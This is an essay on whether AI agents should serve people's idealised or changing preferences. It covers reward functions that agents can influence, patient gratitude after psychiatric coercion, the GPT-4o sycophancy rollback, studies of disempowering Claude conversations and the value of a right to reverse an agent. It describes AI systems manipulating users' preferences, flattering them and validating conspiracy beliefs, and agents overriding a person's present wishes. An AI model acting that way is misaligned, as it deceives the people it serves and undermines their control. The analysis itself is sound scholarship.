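If the agent can change what someone wants, its designer has to decide whether to count the person's wants before the change, after it, or at each moment along the way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express this choice mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

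The standard model of such a problem, a Markov decision process, contains states of the world, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they let the agent's actions change it. R with the subscript θ is the reward function of a person in state θ. If s is the state of the world and a the agent's action, the same step can now receive different scores from different versions of the same person. Over H steps, three obvious ways to add up the scores are:

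- Initial reward: the sum of R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where the person as they were at the start judges every step.
- Real-time reward: the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where the person judges each step as they are at that moment.
- Final reward: the sum of R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where the person as they are at the end judges every step.

Another of their characters, Bob, shows how these can disagree. An AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob in his natural state rates exposure at −100, and Bob the believer rates it at +100. If we count doing nothing as 0 for both, two evenings give these totals:

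| What the AI does | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on either evening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, then exposure | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| Exposure, then nothing | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Exposure on both evenings | −200 | 0 | +200 |

The AI should leave Bob alone if it maximizes initial reward, and convert him at once if it maximizes final reward. The two options have equal real-time reward, because his dismay on the first evening exactly cancels his enthusiasm on the second. A third evening of exposure raises the real-time total to −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so on that measure the AI should convert him.

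Real-time reward lets an agent outweigh a person's early objection with later approval, even though it seems respectful to have each moment judged by the person living through it. Carroll and colleagues consider settings with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. They prove that an agent that plans far enough ahead will change the person if it can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than from the unchanged one. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come close to maximising real-time reward, because they count each click from the user as the user is at that moment.

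Final reward is also appealing because people often understand events best in retrospect. But it ignores Bob's earlier selves, so it gives the agent more freedom to manipulate him than real-time reward does. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training language models on human ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so an answer can score well because flattery, an authoritative tone or hidden information persuaded them that it is good.

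Judging by initial preferences gives the agent no reason to make Bob easier to please, but it has two serious defects. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the agent learns his preferences, the agent will keep him that way, and if he loses interest, it will convert him back over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The second defect is that the agent may keep pursuing an ambition the person has come to hate. In an example they adapt from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The agent encourages him to write, and once he is a poet he hates it, rating every further step at −10. The agent carries on because it counts only his initial preferences.

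### Refusing to influence anyone

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives altogether. The other five try to restrict the agent's influence or to choose a better judge:

| Objective | How it works | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Judges by the preferences the person would have developed without the agent | Can't help people improve on that development, and may still push Derek into poetry |
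| Constrained real-time | Judges moment by moment, but forbids the agent to alter how preferences would have developed | Allows only inaction in most of the examples |
| Myopic | Looks only one step ahead | Makes the agent less capable, and still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged | Judges by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody must choose that set, and serving it may still change the person |
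| ParetoUD | Allows a plan only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction | May allow nothing except inaction |

Having an agent look only one step ahead prevents some slow manipulation, because the agent can't plan to benefit from a changed person. Judged by real-time reward, for example, converting Bob isn't worthwhile in a single step. But Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today and disillusions the user later. A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose it every time, while one that looks further ahead will take the lost trust into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

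Their comparison uses coherent extrapolated volition as an example of the privileged objective. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore doesn't avoid the problem of influence merely by using better preferences. If Derek's idealised values favour becoming a poet, an agent that serves those values may still turn him into someone who rejects them.

ParetoUD is the cautious proposal of Carroll and colleagues themselves. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of the agent's policy π, as judged throughout by the person in state θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

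EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every state θ that the person could reach.

The agent must choose from the policies that pass, and it can't choose one if another passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest. The agent may influence the person as long as every version of the person agrees that this is no worse than doing nothing. In Bob's case they don't all agree, so the agent does nothing.

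This rule demands more than the endorsement requirement. Ruth's approval before and after the sale would not be enough, because a version of Ruth that she could become but never does could also veto it. The same rule could stop an AI from teaching Bob to check his sources, since Bob the believer, who may never exist, would object. Carroll and colleagues accept that their objective can be too cautious to be useful. They suggest that if it leaves an agent nothing to do, designers should ask whether to build the agent at all.

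Carroll and colleagues doubt that a better formula would pick out the version of Bob whose judgement deserves trust, because the same numbers also fit a different story. In that story, piano practice replaces the conspiracy theories. A child rates it at −100, and the devoted young pianist the child becomes rates it at +100. Many people would now side with the person after the change, as Dworkin does, although the table is identical. The numbers measure how much each version likes what happens, but not whether the change improved anyone's judgement.

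Their model also has no direct way to represent preferences about being changed, such as the smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes, and Carroll and colleagues list this among its limitations. The example of her pill suggested that such preferences are important, and adding them to the model might distinguish her case from Bob's. It wouldn't settle every case, because the child at the piano may have no wish to become a pianist, and an agent could also alter people's preferences about being changed.

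### Patients who say thank you

Doctors have defended admitting and treating psychiatric patients against their will on the grounds that the patients are later grateful. *Coercion in psychiatric care*, a survey of the evidence, calls this the "thank you" test and describes a widespread belief among providers that this gratitude makes up for the coercion.

Some patients do become grateful. According to *Coercion in psychiatric care*, one review found that between 33% and 81% of patients later regarded their involuntary admission as justified or the treatment as beneficial. The range is so wide partly because a patient can believe the treatment helped without believing the admission was justified.

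*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports on interviews with 1,353 patients in ten European countries, three months after they were involuntarily admitted. Of these patients, 847 (62.6%) approved of the admission and the rest disapproved. Approval was lower among patients whom staff had medicated by force (57.7%) than among the others (64.6%), and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

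The 1,353 patients interviewed were only two-thirds of the original group, which must have contained about 2,030 people. If all the patients who weren't interviewed disapproved, the true share of approval would be about 42%, and if they all approved, it would be about 75%. The missing patients probably didn't all agree, but patients who resent what a hospital did to them may well be less willing to talk to researchers about it. Also, 152 of those interviewed were still in hospital, and some of them may have thought it wise to sound grateful.

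The results are less favourable after longer follow-up. A Norwegian study, *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, summarises English research that began with 778 involuntary patients in 22 hospitals. Of those the researchers could interview a year later, 40% thought their admission had been justified. Patients who were less satisfied with their treatment in the first week were less likely to think so. This link makes it harder to dismiss their early complaints as symptoms.

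Smaller studies also have mixed results. In a Japanese web survey, *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services*, 19 of the people whom a prefectural governor had ordered into hospital (67.9%) thought their admission had been necessary. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026) found through interviews that patients mostly viewed their inpatient treatment negatively, whether or not it had been voluntary, but many later accepted that it had been necessary, particularly to improve their nutrition.

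None of these percentages alone shows how many people changed their minds, because many patients agree with an involuntary admission from the start. Nearly a third of those in the Norwegian study said soon after arriving that they wanted to be in hospital. A doctor who claims that patients change their minds needs figures for those who objected at first. The MacArthur Coercion Study, which *Coercion in psychiatric care* also describes, followed such patients, and about half of those who had denied needing hospital later changed their view.

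Even when patients do change their minds, the treatment has affected the mind that now approves of it, as the AI affected Bob's. Dworkin's condition helps to distinguish the two cases. If psychosis had convinced a woman that her neighbours were poisoning her, and treatment removed the delusion, she is better able to judge whether she needed help, so her thanks are good evidence that she did. Her thanks would not be good evidence if the drugs had merely left her too tired to object.

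The same reasoning gives equal weight to recovered patients who disapprove. A psychiatrist needs evidence beyond the patients' answers to conclude that the 62.6% who approve have regained their judgement and the other 37.4% haven't. If approval were itself the test of regained judgement, no answer could count against the treatment.

Patients can also be glad of the result and still object to how they got it, as Dax Cowart did. In one follow-up study, 51% of committed patients and 38% of voluntary patients felt that somebody had violated them as a person during their care. And a grateful patient who recovered in hospital doesn't know whether she would have recovered at home as well.

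A patient's later approval can therefore support the claim that her admission turned out well for her, especially if her reasons didn't come from her doctors. It can't give a doctor permission in advance, because she hasn't yet approved when the doctor has to decide, and the European figures suggest that more than a third of such patients won't approve within three months. A patient who asks, while well, to be admitted the next time she falls ill gives her doctor much stronger grounds for admitting her, because the treatment can't have produced a request made before it.

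### Approval in the moment

Companies already train AI systems on approval, and they usually collect it within seconds. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

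The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

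Users approved of the model while experienced testers judged it unfavourably, and the company gave more weight to the users' approval. This comes from the company's account of its own mistake, which doesn't show how much the ratings contributed or what the users who had liked the model thought of it a month later.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments on the effects of flattery, with 2,405 participants. Their 2025 preprint of the same title describes two experiments in detail. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with somebody and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI, which the researchers had set up in a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic version.

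On seven-point scales, participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often, which suggests that it combined flattery with selective information. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that telling participants a response came from an AI did not change the effect, so knowing the source may offer little protection.

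The experiment measured approval straight after the conversation, so it can't show that participants would have withdrawn it on reflection. It also compared two AIs, and the critical one may have caused part of the gap by making people doubt themselves. The case for a distortion is stronger in the other experiment, because participants read about conflicts in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. The sycophantic response moved their view away from that judgement by about 2 points.

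A newer study, Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), gives a more reassuring result. It tested AI advice on 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of decision, both moral and non-moral. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leaning, even though the AI flattered them and disproportionately offered considerations that supported it. Most of the experts surveyed had expected the advice to strengthen that leaning. The information in the advice generally outweighed the sycophancy, although making the AI more sycophantic weakened the shift. Participants did not prefer greater sycophancy, which conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' finding. People may want flattery more when they are discussing their own quarrels than when they are making decisions in an experiment, but neither study tests that explanation.

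### What users rate highly and what they regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in ordinary use of Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. They looked for three dangers: that the conversation could give the user false beliefs, that the user was handing over moral judgements, or that the user was handing over actions that ought to express their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because they usually couldn't see what the user did next.

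Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Ruth's question about moving to her daughter's town would fall into the riskier group.

To compare this with approval, Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three dangers, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, if these users had noticed and disliked what was happening, their ratings should have been lower.

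The pattern changed when conversations contained signs that harm had occurred. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations in which users had acted against their values, or adopted moral judgements that weren't their own, received substantially fewer thumbs-up than average. But the classifier often identified these cases by the user's regret, and people who express regret will tend to give poor ratings, so this result is less informative than it looks.

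Users who had come to hold false beliefs, by contrast, mostly expressed continued belief rather than regret. Some had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and had ended relationships or filed documents because of them. Such conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than average. These users are close to Bob after his conversion. Asking whether they approve would not reveal the problem, however long one waited, unless something else changed their minds.

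Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, which companies use to predict human ratings during training, would discourage disempowering responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such responses and had the preference model choose among up to 32 replies. Choosing the highest-scoring reply neither reduced the rate of disempowering responses nor substantially raised it, although the model's developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Designers could add users' later regret to the training signal, which would help with the messages that people wished they hadn't sent, but not with users who still believe the conspiracy theories, because they have no regret to report.

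## Whether self-interest gives a reason to adopt such an agent

People who still believe a chatbot's conspiracy theories can't warn anyone that it misled them, and someone who hands her life to a much more powerful agent may be no better placed to judge it afterwards. It is safer to think the choice through first. Ruth, the baker whose agent recommends selling up and moving to her daughter's town, might ask whether she has good reason to give any agent the power to carry out such plans. There is a short argument that she does:

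1. The agent will bring about whatever best serves Ruth's idealised values.
2. Ruth's idealised values are her values.
3. A rational person chooses the option that best serves her values.
4. Ruth should therefore switch the agent on, even if she expects to dislike the result.

The reliability argument was about which of two processes should make a decision. This argument adds a claim about motive, that by refusing, Ruth would act against what she cares about.

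The argument conflates two meanings of "her values". When we say that a rational person chooses what best serves her values, we mean the values that can move her as she decides. The agent, however, serves the values she would have after learning more and thinking longer. The two are nearly the same for Fred, who already wants the diamond and only has to learn which box it is in. But if two hundred years of reflection would leave Ruth caring about things that now mean nothing to her, she could follow every step of the argument, accept that the agent has correctly worked out what she would value, and still ask why that gives her a reason to adopt it.

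### Her own good and everything else she cares about

As it stands, the argument doesn't appeal to self-interest, though people often present it that way. Ruth's self-interest is her own good, and her values may include much else. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that theories which base a person's good on her informed desires have traditionally excluded some of those desires. Otherwise the theories couldn't account for someone who knowingly sacrifices her own good for something she wants more.

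Suppose Ruth, once fully informed, would care more about her staff than about her own comfort. An agent that implemented her values might give them the bakery and leave her with a small pension. This would serve her values perfectly but make her worse off, so self-interest would give her a reason not to switch the agent on. An agent that looked after only her good might instead sell the bakery to the highest bidder, and she could fairly complain that it had ignored what mattered most to her.

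A designer could try to build the self-interested version by telling the agent to count only the desires that concern Ruth's own life. Sobel reports that philosophers have found it difficult to say which desires those are. For example, Ruth wants her daughter to be happy, but it is unclear whether her daughter's happiness is part of Ruth's own good or something she wants for her daughter's sake. Whichever version we choose, the agent will work from what an improved Ruth would want, and the actual Ruth still needs a reason to accept it.

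### Why the improved self should have a say

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what could give the improved self this authority if a person's attitudes are what make things good for her. In his example, someone who wants to know the time has good reason to keep her watch's battery charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a better watch tracks it more closely. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and she would have no such reason to keep the battery charged.

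Ruth faces the same choice. If living near her daughter would be good for her whatever her attitudes are, it makes sense to consult an improved Ruth, but only because she is accurate, and a perceptive stranger would do just as well. If what is good for Ruth does depend on her attitudes, she can ask why it should depend on the attitudes she would have if she were improved rather than the ones she has.

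One argument for using idealised desires is that they give more sensible results, such as Fred ending up with the diamond. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks a theory needs some further rationale, since one could build any number of theories that yield the answers we already believe. He makes an exception for revisionary theories, which propose a replacement for our ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many prominent defenders of idealised desires offered their theories as revisionary, so the objection applies to fewer philosophers than it first seems to. It is still a problem for the adoption argument, because Ruth could learn that "good for her" has a new and improved definition without learning why she should want what it picks out.

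Sobel's own answer is better. He considers how a careful researcher would find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes most. The researcher would have the taster cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she was equally hungry each time, and vary the order. Nobody needs to know the answer beforehand, and the test can even be double-blind. These precautions make sense because they show the taster what each flavour is actually like. Similarly, Sobel argues, we inform people's desires so that those desires respond to the options as they really are. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not realising how badly suited they are, wants the marriage she falsely imagines, which isn't on offer.

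This gives Ruth a reason she can recognise. If she refuses to move because she pictures a lonely flat in a strange town, when the flat is actually round the corner from an old friend, she is mistaken about what she is refusing. Sobel also argues that she need not feel alienated from a good merely because she doesn't want it yet. Visitors ask locals where to eat, and it would be very odd to refuse to ask because the resulting desires wouldn't be one's own.

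But the ice cream test only improves how the taster samples the flavours, while other parts of idealisation change the taster herself. Yudkowsky's dynamic can remove desires Ruth wishes she didn't have, make her cleverer, and take her through decades of growing up. If a researcher gave the taster a new palate before recording her favourite flavour, we would learn little about what she had liked when she came in. Sobel's rationale therefore supports an agent that acts on what Ruth would want if she saw her options clearly, but not obviously one that acts on what she would want after becoming someone else.

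Sobel rejects another suggestion, which he attributes to Bernard Williams, that anyone who deliberates rationally already has a general interest in being factually informed. Rational deliberators may have this interest, but it gives Ruth much more reason to read what the agent has found out about the buyer than to let the agent sell to him based on what she would have thought if she had read it.

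### The mirrors and the puppies

Carlsmith describes a thought experiment that is an extreme test of the adoption argument. He imagines choosing between a world of happy puppies and the world favoured by a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. That second world contains intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. The enlarged Carlsmith says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When asked whether any of it is conscious, he says he thinks the closest short answer is no. He also warns gravely that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

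By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. The adoption argument implies that he should therefore choose the mirrors now, but he doesn't see why he must. He would come to value them under certain conditions, but he still has to decide what to make of that fact about himself. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, along with whatever in him had produced it. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing, so Ruth has to decide whether to let the improved Ruth speak for her, and no calculation could have given her the answer in advance.

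Carlsmith doesn't use this as a licence to ignore good advice, though it looks like one. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that can leave his body and see anything in space and time, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost a great deal, and would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something. He trusts it less as he imagines it copying itself, building a civilisation and growing steadily stranger, though there is no exact point at which he should stop listening.

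Carlsmith's view does not plausibly let Ruth dismiss what she would think after a month in her daughter's town. After that month, she would be much like the ghost he trusts, and the present Ruth has ordinary reasons to respect that later self's judgement. The argument for adopting such an agent is weakest for agents that idealise most deeply, and she should also expect to dislike their results the most.

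### When it pays to become someone who would choose differently

Self-interest can favour an arrangement whose results a person would reject, as Parfit (1984) shows in *Reasons and Persons*. He discusses the self-interest theory, according to which each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that her life should go as well as possible for her. A person who pursues this aim will not necessarily achieve it.

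One of his characters, Kate, is a writer who wants above all to make her books as good as she can. She works so hard that she is often exhausted and depressed, and on many days she would be better off if she stopped. But she would stop only if she cared less about the books, and then the work would bore her and her life as a whole would go worse. It is therefore in her interest to remain someone who often acts against her own interest.

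In another example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all anyway, so that nobody can identify him. He swallows a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. When the robber repeats his threat, the man says he loves his children and so asks him to go ahead. The robber has nothing to gain by staying, because threats no longer work on the man. Taking the drug was therefore the man's most sensible option, even though it left him unable to make sensible choices.

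Parfit adds that the self-interest theory may even be self-effacing, meaning that people would do best by its standard if they believed some other theory. Suppose that others can tell who will break a promise once keeping it is no longer in their interest, and that they refuse to make agreements with such people. Someone might then benefit from sincerely believing that breaking a promise is irrational even when it would be in their interest. Parfit denies that this would prove the self-interest theory false, since a belief can be useful without being true.

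So Ruth's expected dislike isn't a decisive objection. If she makes bad decisions whenever the bakery is involved, she might be better off with an agent that she can't argue with and will often resent. It might even be best for her to come to believe that its decisions are always right.

Even if Ruth has good reason to adopt the agent, she can't infer that its decisions would be right. David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the act is bad for the person. Parfit disagrees in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (2001), and the robbery shows why. The man had an excellent reason to take the drug, but inviting a robber to shoot his children was still irrational. Ruth could likewise be right to switch the agent on and also be right, a year later, to think it has made a dreadful decision about her savings.

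Parfit's examples also do not close the gap in the adoption argument. The father takes the drug, which wears off, because he wants his children to live, and he wants that before, during and after the emergency. He gives up control of the means in order to get something he already cares about. Ruth can do the same if she hands over her accounts to avoid bankruptcy. But no example of this kind shows that she has a motive to let an agent pursue ends that she would acquire only through idealisation.

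### What the right to reverse is worth

Suppose Ruth decides that she does care what a better-informed version of herself would want. She still has to consider whether the agent has worked this out correctly. She can keep using her own judgement, adopt the agent irrevocably, or adopt it with a right to undo the arrangement after a year. The following invented numbers measure how well each result would serve the values she has decided to go by.

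| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| Ruth keeps her own judgement | 0 |
| The agent has read her correctly and stays on | +10 |
| The agent has read her correctly, but she reverses it | −1 |
| The agent has misread her, and she reverses it | −4 |
| The agent has misread her and stays on | −30 |

Her judgement after a year is decent but imperfect. She reverses a bad arrangement 90% of the time, and she also reverses a good one 30% of the time. If the agent has read her correctly, adopting it with the right to reverse is therefore worth

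0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7

and if it has misread her,

−0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 30 = −6.6.

Let p be the probability that the agent has read her correctly. Irrevocable adoption is worth 10p − 30(1 − p), and reversible adoption is worth 6.7p − 6.6(1 − p).

| p | Own judgement | Adopt irrevocably | Adopt with a right to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | −14.0 | −1.3 |
| 60% | 0 | −6.0 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
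| 95% | 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Ruth should keep her own judgement if p is below about 50%, and adopt the agent irrevocably only if p is above about 88%. Between those values, she does best to adopt it with the right to reverse the adoption. At 60%, she should adopt the agent only if she has that right.

When p is above 88%, the right to dismiss the agent does Ruth more harm than good, because she will occasionally dismiss one that was serving her well. But she has to estimate p before she has seen how the agent does, and most of her evidence may come from the agent or the people selling it, so she has reason to be wary when advocates of irrevocable adoption say that a superb agent would be right far more than 88% of the time. She also stands to lose more from a bad agent than she would gain from a good one. If the loss from being stuck with an agent that has misread her were 100 instead of 30,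 irrevocable adoption wouldn't be worthwhile until p passed 91%, and it wouldn't beat reversible adoption until p was about 96%.

The right to reverse is worth having only if she uses it somewhat selectively. If she would reverse 60% of good arrangements instead of 30%, then at p = 80% reversible adoption is worth only 1.4, less than the 2.0 she would get from irrevocable adoption. So a person who knows that she panics at every change may have reason to give up the right, or to make herself wait before using it. She could also lose most of the right's value without noticing if the agent can make her content with whatever it does. Suppose that, as a result, she never reverses a good arrangement and reverses a bad one only 10% of the time. At p = 80%, reversible adoption is then worth about 2.5, barely more than irrevocable adoption.

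It also matters who holds the right. Yudkowsky writes that a system implementing extrapolated volition would be built to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated volitions would not want it. But that leaves the decision to the extrapolation, which may itself be wrong. The right in the table belongs to the actual Ruth, so it can still work when the agent is wrong about her.

The table leaves out one kind of doubt. If Carlsmith is right, whether the improved Ruth speaks for Ruth is something Ruth has to choose, not a fact she is unsure of, so it makes little sense to give it a probability. The right to reverse also helps here, because it lets her put off part of that choice until she has seen what the improved Ruth's wishes look like in practice.

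### One person's agent or everyone's

So far the agent has served only Ruth. An agent powerful enough to reshape the world would affect everybody, and its designers would have to choose whose values to extrapolate. The LessWrong commenter wedrifid argued that a person should prefer an agent that extrapolates only their own values. If you were in a group with ten others whose values differed irreconcilably from yours, you would probably find the group's extrapolated volition fairly abhorrent. An agent that extrapolated only your values would still take the other ten into account, exactly as much as you would want it to.

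TheOtherDave agreed that this follows if each person is a single agent, but he doubted that assumption. He thought of himself as a shifting coalition whose members might each do better in some other grouping. This complicates the case for agents that each serve one person, but it gives Ruth little reason to prefer an agent that serves everybody, because most of what she cares about presumably matters more to her than to the average stranger.

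Adding other people therefore changes the argument for adoption. With her own agent, Ruth's main risk was that it would misread her. A group's agent could read everyone perfectly and still produce a world she hates, so greater accuracy won't necessarily give her a reason to adopt it. Yudkowsky says it is a real possibility that 80% of people would prove selfish once their values were extrapolated, and would vote to exclude the other 20%.

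The right to reverse is also harder to arrange for a group. Suppose any one of the eleven members of wedrifid's group could cancel the arrangement, and each would mistakenly cancel a good one 30% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that a good arrangement survives is then 0.7¹¹, or about 2%. If cancelling takes six votes, the chance rises to about 92%, which is better than when Ruth decided alone, but Ruth can't cancel an arrangement that the other ten want to keep.

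Given all this, it may seem that anyone thinking of their own interests should side with wedrifid. Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone begin with the fact that other people can reason in the same way. He wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over what the first powerful AI should value. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent serving you alone is worth 10 to you, one serving any single rival is worth −10, and one serving the whole group is worth 3. If the eleven of you fight for control with equal chances, and the fight costs each of you 2, then fighting is worth

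(1/11) × 10 − (10/11) × 10 − 2 ≈ −10.2.

Even a completely selfish person would prefer the shared agent.

This argument depends on nobody expecting to win. A programmer who already has control and fears no retaliation would get 10 from her own agent and 3 from the shared one, so self-interest gives her no reason to share. Yudkowsky offers her moral reasons instead, which are good reasons to be fair but don't appeal to self-interest. He imagines someone called Dennis who says it is fair for Dennis to own the world, and asks what general advice the rest of us would give a programmer if we couldn't replace Dennis's name with our own. He also imagines terrorists programming a powerful AI, and follows the advice he would want them to follow. Finally, he thinks programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

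The obvious compromise is to give everyone an agent of their own. Yudkowsky thinks this could make sense as a final arrangement but objects to it as a starting point. Someone would have to set the rules for how the agents interact and who counts as an individual, and separate agents could not rewrite those rules if the programmers had got them wrong. A collective process could later give people separate agents, but people who started with separate agents could not switch to a collective process. This is again an argument from reversibility, and it is strong when the rules would last forever. It matters much less for an agent that can only sell a bakery, because ordinary law already settles how Ruth's agent and the buyer's agent may treat each other, and governments can change the law.

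### What people do when offered the choice

Experiments can show what makes people willing to hand over decisions, though not whether adopting such an agent would be rational. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid people to predict students' test scores and offered them a good but imperfect statistical model. About three quarters chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts a little, compared with only about a third when they had to accept the forecasts unchanged. Those who could adjust the forecasts also predicted more accurately on average, largely because more of them relied on the model.

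This partly supports the reversible option. But in a further experiment, being able to adjust the forecasts slightly persuaded people nearly as well as being able to adjust them more. Someone calculating the value of reversal as in the table would care a great deal about how much she could undo. People seem to like having some control for its own sake, and a company could exploit this by giving Ruth a few settings that don't affect anything important.

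David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) measured this liking in *The Control Premium*. Participants chose whether to bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given their own beliefs about who was more likely to be right, betting on themselves would have maximized their expected earnings 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. If Ruth is like them, her own judgement should start a little above 0 in the table, which would slightly raise the accuracy she should demand of an agent.

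Some people do want to be overruled. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked people with bipolar disorder about self-binding directives, in which someone who is well asks for treatment during a future episode even if she refuses it at the time. Of 565 people who explained their views, 82% were in favour, and most of those said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. They had usually lived through such episodes, so they knew from experience what they were like both well and ill. Ruth has no experience of being the person she would become after two hundred years of reflection. A directive also gives authority to a person's own settled judgement, whereas Ruth would have to take authority away from hers if she accepted the adoption argument.

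People who want to be bound in principle may also decline an actual commitment. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit unless they passed a urine test for nicotine six months later. Only 11% accepted, although this is about as favourable a case for self-binding as one could find. The aim is clear, many smokers already share it, and the only stake is money they put in themselves. The offer still raised the share of smokers who passed the test by about 3 percentage points, and the effect persisted in a surprise test after a year.

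People's willingness to delegate to an agent doesn't prove that they want it to serve their better selves, either. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine and chose its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, fewer than one in five were honest. The vague goal let them profit from a false report without making it themselves. Ruth might likewise be attracted to an agent that would dismiss her oldest employee and spare her the decision. She would be adopting it willingly and in her own interest, to serve a wish that her idealised self might be ashamed of.

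## Designs that give the person's approval a role

Some designs fall between an agent that does whatever Ruth says and one that stops listening to her once it has worked out her idealised values. They differ in whose approval the agent needs, when it needs it, and what the person approves.

To compare them, suppose that Ruth loves running the bakery, but the agent has correctly worked out that her idealised values favour selling it and moving to her daughter's town. An afternoon's explanation would not persuade her, though about a year of long visits and conversations would. A buyer has made an offer, and her landlord wants her to sign a new fifteen-year lease by the end of the month. An agent that obeyed her present wishes would help her sign the lease, and one that ignored them would sell the bakery.

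### Wishes that may forbid but rarely command

Yudkowsky wants CEV to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" He thinks even an 80% chance that our remote future selves will crave cheesecake may not be a good reason for an AI to encourage people to fill their lives with it now. But he thinks that chance is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

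His rule is that distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that", but he gives no formula. Suppose each step away from the present person halves the force of a positive wish but weakens a warning by only a tenth. After five steps, the wish keeps about 3% of its force and the warning about 59%. This is sensible when a mistaken warning rules out one option, while a mistaken command leaves the person with no other choice.

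The rule protects Ruth much less from an agent that stops her from doing something than from one that pushes her into it. But when someone has only two options, blocking one forces them to take the other. Ruth's agent wouldn't sell the bakery because of such a distant wish, but it might well prevent her from signing the lease, because the improved Ruth would regret being tied to the shop for fifteen years. The landlord would then let the premises to somebody else, and she would lose the bakery anyway.

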